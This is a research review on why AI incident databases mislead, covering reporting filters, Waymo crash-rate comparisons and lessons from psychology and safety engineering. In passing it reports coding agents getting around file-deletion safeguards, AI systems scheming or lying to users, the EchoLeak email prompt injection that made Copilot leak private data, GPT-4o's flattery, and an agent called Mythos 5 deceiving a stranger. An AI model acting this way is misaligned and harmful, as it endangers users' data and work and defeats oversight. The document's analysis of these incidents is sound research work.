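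In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The case has an entry in AIAAIC. To get there, it had to pass the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe:

1. Detection: the harm has to be noticeable. Nobody could miss an armed police response.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise that an AI system failed. The police came because of the detector's alert, so the connection was easy to make.
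3. Recording: somebody has to make a record that survives. Police and schools usually keep records of such events.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it. Police handcuffing a student over a bag of chips is an obvious news story.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report, as AIAAIC did.
6. Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition. An AI system was involved and a student lost their liberty, so this one probably fits all three.

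Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use this case as an example and call the detector's error ordinary. They blame the severity of the incident on the procedure, which had no human confirmation before the armed response. If somebody had looked at the picture and dismissed the alert, the detector would have made the same mistake, but there would probably be no database entry. We therefore can't use entries like this one to work out how often the detector raises false alarms.

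Even fairly generous filters remove most cases. If 70% of the cases reaching each of the six filters pass it, about 12% (0.7⁶) end up in the database. For another type of harm with a 50% pass rate at each filter, under 2% do. With 1,000 real cases of each type, the database would contain about 118 of the first and 16 of the second, and a reader would think the first was seven times as common.

Mengesha and colleagues think that sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain are the most likely to end up in incident databases. As a contrasting case, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it, so nobody has identified the pattern by the time the company replaces the model.

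Some types of failure rarely appear in the databases because they make poor news stories. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for them in 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that showed scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions or lying to users. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and people lost important work.

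### What the entries have taught

Incident databases are most reliable when a researcher only needs to know that something happened. Allmendinger and colleagues used them this way to check what companies tell investors. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted incidents and company filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after.

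In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk the company's filings covered. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which was a type of risk the filings did not cover.

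The true share of undisclosed harms is probably higher than half, because harms spread across society are less likely to reach a database and companies almost never disclose them. The databases also overrepresent large companies, which disclose more. Eight companies had already disclosed the relevant risk in 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. The study could not include private companies such as OpenAI, because they don't make these filings.

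Jiao and colleagues examined 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The most common harms affected how others saw or depicted a child, the child's dignity, or the child's mental state. These harms occurred more often with misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than with a defect in the model. For example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app in 2023 to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users could not have helped them.

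This is a useful warning to anyone who tests only the model, but the finding about causes is weak. Before the coders resolved their disagreements, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. By the usual convention, that is barely enough for tentative conclusions, and the researchers treat the finding as provisional. News reports also contain little detail about what went wrong inside a model, so the coding may undercount model defects.

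The databases also contain information about what happened after incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified the responses in 6,893 entries. More than three-quarters of the entries included responses, such as lawsuits, restrictions and denials, that were missing from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. But the researchers recorded only what one news article per entry reported, so they counted a promised fix whether or not the company made it.

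### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share recorded

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. If the count doubles, any of the three could be the cause. In the filter example, raising the pass rate from 70% to 75% at every stage would increase the number of entries by about 51%, even if the AI systems and the amount people used them stayed the same.

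Deciding what to count is also difficult. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. A language model that searched the AIID counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described general patterns instead of individual events. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The count therefore either tripled or grew at least 5,000-fold, depending on the database and counting method.

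They then tried to estimate the true numbers from surveys and company data. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with poor responses, and about 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with poor responses. By these estimates, the number of conversations with poor responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

The falling rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects only the improvement that OpenAI measured in its own models. OpenAI had published how often its models gave undesired answers in a set of difficult conversations about self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those percentages to all chatbots. The rates are also probably too high, because most real conversations are presumably less difficult than those in the test.

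*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance firm, attempts a broader comparison. It combines AIID entries, lawsuits and companies' moderation records into an index of incidents, and user numbers, spending and similar measures into an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index grew about 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

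Poorer recording could explain all of that fall only if the share of incidents recorded had shrunk to about a fifth of what it was. Trout and colleagues suspect underreporting has grown, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Their index also counts banned accounts and removed content, which may be harms a company prevented. They conclude that use is growing faster than incidents, but not that overall risk is low. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

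Incident databases leave out most of the harm AI systems prevent. Nobody files an entry when a chatbot talks someone out of hurting themselves, or when a weapons detector correctly doesn't flag a bag of chips. A database therefore can't show whether a system does more harm than good, or does better than what people used before.

### Missing logs

An entry also seldom includes much about why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that the databases lack three things an investigator would need: logs of what an agent did, details of how its developer built and configured it, and information about the tools it used.

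One example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user doing anything. Copilot might have mistaken the instructions for a request from the user, or it might have distinguished them from the user's requests and followed them anyway. The public descriptions fit both explanations about equally well, which means a likelihood ratio of about 1. To decide between them, investigators would need the text that Copilot received, its written reasoning and its replies. AISI had this kind of record when it replayed the July 2026 incident.

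Even with good logs, investigators may struggle to find the cause of a failure. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. The company had full access to the model and its training, but could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have together caused the problem.

Useful logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. News articles about an incident can appear months or years later. Keeping everything would help investigators, but it would also mean storing many private conversations.

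### Driverless cars and the miles without a crash

Driverless cars are unusual because we have good estimates of their exposure. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required operators to report crashes, including many minor ones. Waymo, the largest US operator, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a person at the wheel. By June 2026 that total had reached 271.3 million miles in five areas.

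Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. It builds the human benchmark in three steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes in the same areas and divides them by the miles people drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its own cars were using, which excludes freeways.
2. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
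3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

In this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of an expected 58. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

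Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, but Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries have no such correction, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Waymo produced these figures itself. Its peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered an earlier 56.7 million miles. In that study, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

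The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers. For its study *Rise of the machines*, researchers read the federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 22% of the crashes met that standard or might have. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes by driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, although Waymo supplied the mileage for its cars.

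The same crashes look very different as a list and as a rate:

| Crashes | As a list | As a rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All automated vehicles in the US, 2024 to 2025 | Up from 537 to 1,021 | Down from about 9.4 to 5.4 |
| Waymo, any injury, to June 2026 | About 180 | 0.67, against 3.77 for people |
| Waymo, serious enough for the police, IIHS study | 64 | 1.28, against 4.06 for people |

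The figures for all automated vehicles come from Mengesha and colleagues, who had to estimate the miles. They scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. With either estimate alone, the 2025 rate is about 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate still falls.

A list of incidents can also mislead readers about a system's weaknesses. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end collisions that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. These collisions still make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes because the cars avoid other types even more successfully. At intersections, for example, they had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Someone reading only the crash reports, without these comparisons, might think the cars are especially prone to rear-end collisions.

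The reports also include many crashes that would never appear in records of human drivers' crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. People don't usually call the police about a bump like that, so comparing the raw lists would make driverless cars look worse than they are. A database of news stories, by contrast, usually misses most failures.

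The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is stronger than the evidence for how much less often. In San Francisco, the company found 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes serious enough to involve the police. The two comparisons cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo adjusted its benchmark for where its cars drive. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results don't show how they would do elsewhere.

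Almost all the evidence that these cars are safer comes from uneventful miles. The crash reports are still needed to show what kinds of crash remain, but without the mileage nobody could tell whether 180 injury crashes was a good or bad record.

### Near misses and reporting duties

Other companies publish less than Waymo does. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that, according to IIHS, the patchwork of US data makes it hard to compare crash rates accurately. The data are even worse for most other AI systems.

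Mengesha and colleagues propose that researchers first ask how many harmful events happen per year among a stated group exposed to a stated opportunity for harm. If nobody can estimate the answer to within a factor of 100, they recommend saying so instead of reporting a trend. In their own trial, they could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies or in deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks often go unreported.

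Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version, the tools the model could use and, where privacy allows, the relevant parts of its logs. They also want developers to keep complete logs for a set period and give investigators access when an incident is serious enough. Companies can ignore these recommendations unless a law requires something similar.

Records of near misses would provide evidence about failures before they hurt anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting these records in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Trout and colleagues suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, run a voluntary and anonymous database, modelled on one NASA runs for aviation. They also want to require companies to disclose severe incidents.

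Some laws already require incident reporting, but the duties are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers actual harm and excludes near misses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

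California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, who must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents can include events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect in January 2027.

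None of these laws requires companies to publish their reports. Authorities may therefore learn about failures that never reach the press, but Mengesha and colleagues expect little increase in public data. Companies also disclose few incidents voluntarily. Of the 1,901 incidents in the study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies reported only 33 in their own filings.

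## What psychology and safety engineering learned from studying mostly errors

Psychologists and safety engineers relied on failures, and argued about what failures prove, long before anyone kept a database of AI incidents. In psychology, a failure is usually an answer that breaks a norm, such as the rules of grammar or probability. In safety engineering, it is an accident or an event that could easily have become one.

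### A child who says "goed"

A three-year-old who says "walked" may have learned to add "-ed" for the past tense, or may be repeating a word heard from adults. Both explanations predict "walked", so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Adults don't say "goed", so a child who says it is probably applying a rule.

Children rarely make errors like "goed". In 1992 Gary Marcus and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms from the speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. Children also used the correct forms for a long time before their first error. Marcus and colleagues concluded that children store words like "went" in memory and apply the regular "-ed" rule when they fail to recall one. Someone who collected only the errors would miss the role of memory.

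A correct answer can also reveal the rule. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete a sentence about the pair. Most said "wugs", a word they could not have heard before.

Neither result shows what form the rule takes in a child's mind. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network on English verbs. It made errors like the children's, although nobody had programmed a rule into it. The children's errors had ruled out pure imitation, but psychologists kept arguing for years about whether children use an explicit rule or looser associations like the network's.

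### Errors of judgement

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied errors to find out how people judge probabilities. In one experiment they asked whether the letter R appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. R is more common as the third letter, but most people chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and that words that start with R are easier to think of.

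Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether letters such as R appear more often in first or third place in English words. Lopes (1991), in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality*, asks why they chose R and not B. B is more common in first place, so people would answer "first" whether they relied on ease of recall or knew the facts. R is a better test because it is more common in third place, so only people who relied on ease of recall would answer "first". But of the 20 consonants Lopes counts, 12 are more common in first place and 8 in third, and Kahneman and Tversky used only consonants from the group of 8. A person who always answered "first" would get every consonant in the experiment wrong, but would get 60% of the 20 right.

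Lopes concludes that experiments designed to reveal how people make judgements are systematically misleading about how good those judgements are. Readers often used them to assess people's judgement anyway. About a fifth of the citations of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known article came from outside psychology, and Lopes found that all of these were for the unqualified claim that people are poor decision-makers.

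People may not even judge letter frequencies by ease of recall. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people about a wider range of letters. Their estimates roughly followed the real frequencies, though they underestimated high frequencies and overestimated low ones. Ease of recall predicted the estimates less well than the real frequencies did.

### Which studies people cite

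In *The Citation Bias* (1984), Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach compared how often researchers cited studies of good and poor judgement. They found 84 experimental studies from 1972 to 1981, of which 47 reported poor performance and 37 reported good performance. Other researchers had cited the poor-performance studies an average of 27.8 times each and the good-performance studies 4.7 times. The poor-performance studies were 56% of the total but received about 88% of the citations. The research was fairly balanced, and most of the distortion came from what people chose to cite.

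Evans (1984), in *In defense of the citation bias in the judgment literature*, objected that they had left out research on deductive reasoning, where they would have struggled to find reports of good performance. This criticism of the sample is fair, but such reports might be scarce because people reason badly or because nobody publishes studies in which people reason well. An average can also depend heavily on a few famous articles, and Kahneman and Tversky's are among the most cited in psychology.

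Krueger and Funder (2004) argued in *Towards a balanced social psychology* that social psychologists mostly study how people go wrong, for example by obeying cruel orders, failing to help strangers or reasoning badly. One cause, they thought, was that breaking a norm seems more informative than following it. Another was that researchers treat good judgement as the null hypothesis, the default that an experiment can reject but not confirm, so an experiment in which people do well seems to have found nothing.

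They also complained that psychologists had collected errors that contradict one another, without a theory of how people get things right. A list by the economist John Conlisk, which Gigerenzer (2018) quotes in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, includes both seeing patterns in random data and mistaking patterned data for random. People could make both errors in different situations, but to predict when they will make each one, we would also need to know when they judge correctly.

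Gigerenzer himself argues that researchers see systematic biases where there is only random error or no error at all, and that many real errors depend on how the experimenter words the question. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Most people can't work out from these percentages the chance that someone who tests positive is ill, but it is easier with counts. Of 100 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while 9 of the 90 healthy people also test positive, so the chance is 9 in 18, or one half.

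In a study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% solved a similar problem about breast cancer screening. After training to turn the percentages into counts, 87% did. Their first answers were therefore poor evidence that they could not reason this way. A language model's wrong answer may likewise reflect the form of the question rather than a lack of ability.

Gigerenzer also cites a review that looked for evidence that the biases harm people outside the laboratory. The review covered more than 100 studies of inconsistent preferences and found none showing that someone could repeatedly take a person's money by exploiting the inconsistency. He concedes that this lack of evidence does not show that the biases are harmless.

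Defenders of the research have several replies. Kahneman compared it to medicine, where a textbook about diseases doesn't imply that nobody is healthy. He and Tversky had also explained that they studied errors because errors often reveal the process behind a judgement. Kruger and Savitsky (2004) see some truth in Krueger and Funder's charge but call it overstated, and think the supposed harms are more imagined than real. Dunning (2004), in *But what would a balanced approach look like?*, suggests that a more positive psychology might ask how people can do better, not how well they already do. *The wrong standard* (2004) describes balance as a political remedy and calls for more systematic research instead.

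The comparison with medicine defends the experiments well, but not the way other people used them. Doctors can say how common a disease is because someone has also counted healthy people. The letters Kahneman and Tversky tested were never a sample for estimating how often people misjudge frequencies.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

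The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly because of the crash. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

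There is also statistical evidence that organisations learn from failure. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Rockets are a good subject because launch failures are hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010), so the record should be nearly complete.

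But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* found a flaw in the usual method for such studies, which it says Madsen and Desai used. The method estimates how the chance of failure changes with the numbers of past successes and failures. When the researchers applied it to random data, in which nobody could have learned anything, the results usually indicated significant learning from failure.

If a series of launches is grouped by how many failures came before each one, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because a new group starts after each failure. Within a group, the failure therefore always comes after the largest number of successes, so the method estimates that successes make failure more likely. If the true failure rate is constant, something has to offset that apparent increase, so the method also estimates that past failures make later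 ones less likely.

The researchers then examined liver transplants in the United States. The usual method again indicated learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. With a better method, a death within a day of a transplant was associated with an increase of about 0.8 percentage points in the next patient's risk at the same centre, from a base of roughly 1.1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference. This is some evidence against rapid learning, but a centre that took six months to revise its procedures after a death could have learned a lot without affecting the next ten operations.

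*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* does not claim to refute the earlier studies, which varied the method in ways that may have reduced the problem. It also notes that in a 2013 study, heart surgeons improved after their own successes but not after their failures, the opposite of the rocket result. That study also used the usual method, but the flaw tends to make people appear to learn from failure, so it can't easily explain the surgeons' result.

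Even if the rocket result is right, it measures how organisations respond to events, which may differ from how much they could have learned. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and hit one of its boosters, but Atlantis returned safely. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit the wing of Columbia, which broke up on its way home, killing seven astronauts. The Atlantis strike had already shown that large pieces of foam could come off and hit the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet only after losing Columbia.

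### Flights on which nothing went wrong

An earlier shuttle disaster shows what people can miss by looking only at failures. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, and on some flights hot gas had damaged them. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would make the seals less reliable. The forecast was for about 31°F, just below freezing. Seven earlier flights had damaged seals, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and those seven alone showed no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the disaster pointed out that the pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

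| Temperature at the joint | Flights with damaged seals | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

A seal failed on Challenger, and the seven people on board died. The 16 earlier flights without seal damage were essential evidence, because all of them had taken place in warmer weather.

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel bases his approach to safety on studying ordinary success. In a 2014 book he called this approach Safety-II and said it should aim for as many things as possible to go right, whereas the traditional approach, which he called Safety-I, tries to minimize what goes wrong. He argues that work usually succeeds because people adjust to conditions nobody planned for, and that the same adjustments occasionally cause accidents. Investigators who study only accidents see these adjustments only when they fail, and tend to recommend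 forbidding them.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an operating theatre with a new patient monitoring system. The standard display did not let staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before every operation technicians connected and labelled the sensors in a particular way and moved the readings to another window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. An incident database would not include this workaround, because it succeeded, but removing the option to rearrange the display would have made the system more dangerous.

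Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice because software that pilots had not been told about pushed the nose down. The first crash was in Indonesia in October 2018. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the motor the software was using, and landed safely. Their report did not mention that step, and the next crew did not take it. The two flights are close to a matched comparison of a success and a failure, but investigators could make it only after the crash had killed 189 people.

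NASA researchers Holbrook and Null (2023) similarly argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that studying mostly errors makes pilots look like the main danger, because it leaves out the problems they handle safely. Studies implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, but pilots also deal with a malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Over ten years, worldwide jet traffic came to roughly 244 million flights and 388 accidents. By those percentages, human error played a part in up to about 310 accidents, while pilots handled a malfunction on about 49 million flights that ended safely.

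Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash, but if pilots prevented an accident on only one in 10,000 of the 49 million flights, they prevented about 4,900 accidents. Holbrook and Null worry that designers who have data only on errors will remove people's ability to intervene without knowing what that ability contributes. They cite Uber's 2016 argument that air taxis should become fully autonomous as quickly as possible for safety. Removing the human may still be the right decision, as Waymo's crash rates suggest for some city streets, but we can't establish that from figures on human error alone.

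Safety-II has serious critics. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2020 that Safety-I is a caricature of safety engineering, because since at least the 1950s engineers have analysed hazards before anything goes wrong. In 2022 the psychologist Dominic Cooper argued that there is little evidence that Safety-II makes workplaces safer. Studying success can also encourage complacency. Before the Challenger disaster, several shuttles returned safely with damaged seals, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

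### Copying, replaying and opening a model

Several of these lessons apply to AI almost unchanged. The O-ring table has the same form as a comparison between failed and successful runs of an AI agent. Like the question about the letter R, the adversary that beat KataGo exposes a weakness well but can't show how often the program goes wrong. NASA's warning about design also applies to safety training, where a defence judged only by the jailbreaks it stops can leave a model refusing harmless requests.

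Researchers have less reason to wait for natural errors in AI, because they can copy a model and run it again. Nobody can put the Indonesian crew back in the cockpit with one extra sentence in the previous pilots' report, but AISI did something very similar when it replayed Mythos 5's attack. Researchers can therefore get matched comparisons from a single AI failure if somebody has kept the logs.

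Researchers can also look inside an AI model. Psychologists needed errors like "goed", or tests with invented words, because they couldn't observe how a child produced "walked". Researchers could explain the modular addition network without any errors to study, although this advantage shrinks as models get larger.

Safety-II's confidence in improvisation may be the hardest lesson to transfer to AI. A technician who rearranges a display usually wants the patient to live, so giving the technician some freedom makes the system safer. Mythos 5 also improvised when the permitted methods failed, but by deceiving a stranger. Employers can often assume that a nurse or a pilot has good aims, but developers need evidence of an agent's aims before they give it similar freedom.

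Two copies of a model are also likely to miss the same things, whereas two pilots have different training and habits, so one may notice what the other misses. An attack that works on one copy will probably work on millions. But a developer who finds the cause of a failure in one copy can correct all of them at once, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.
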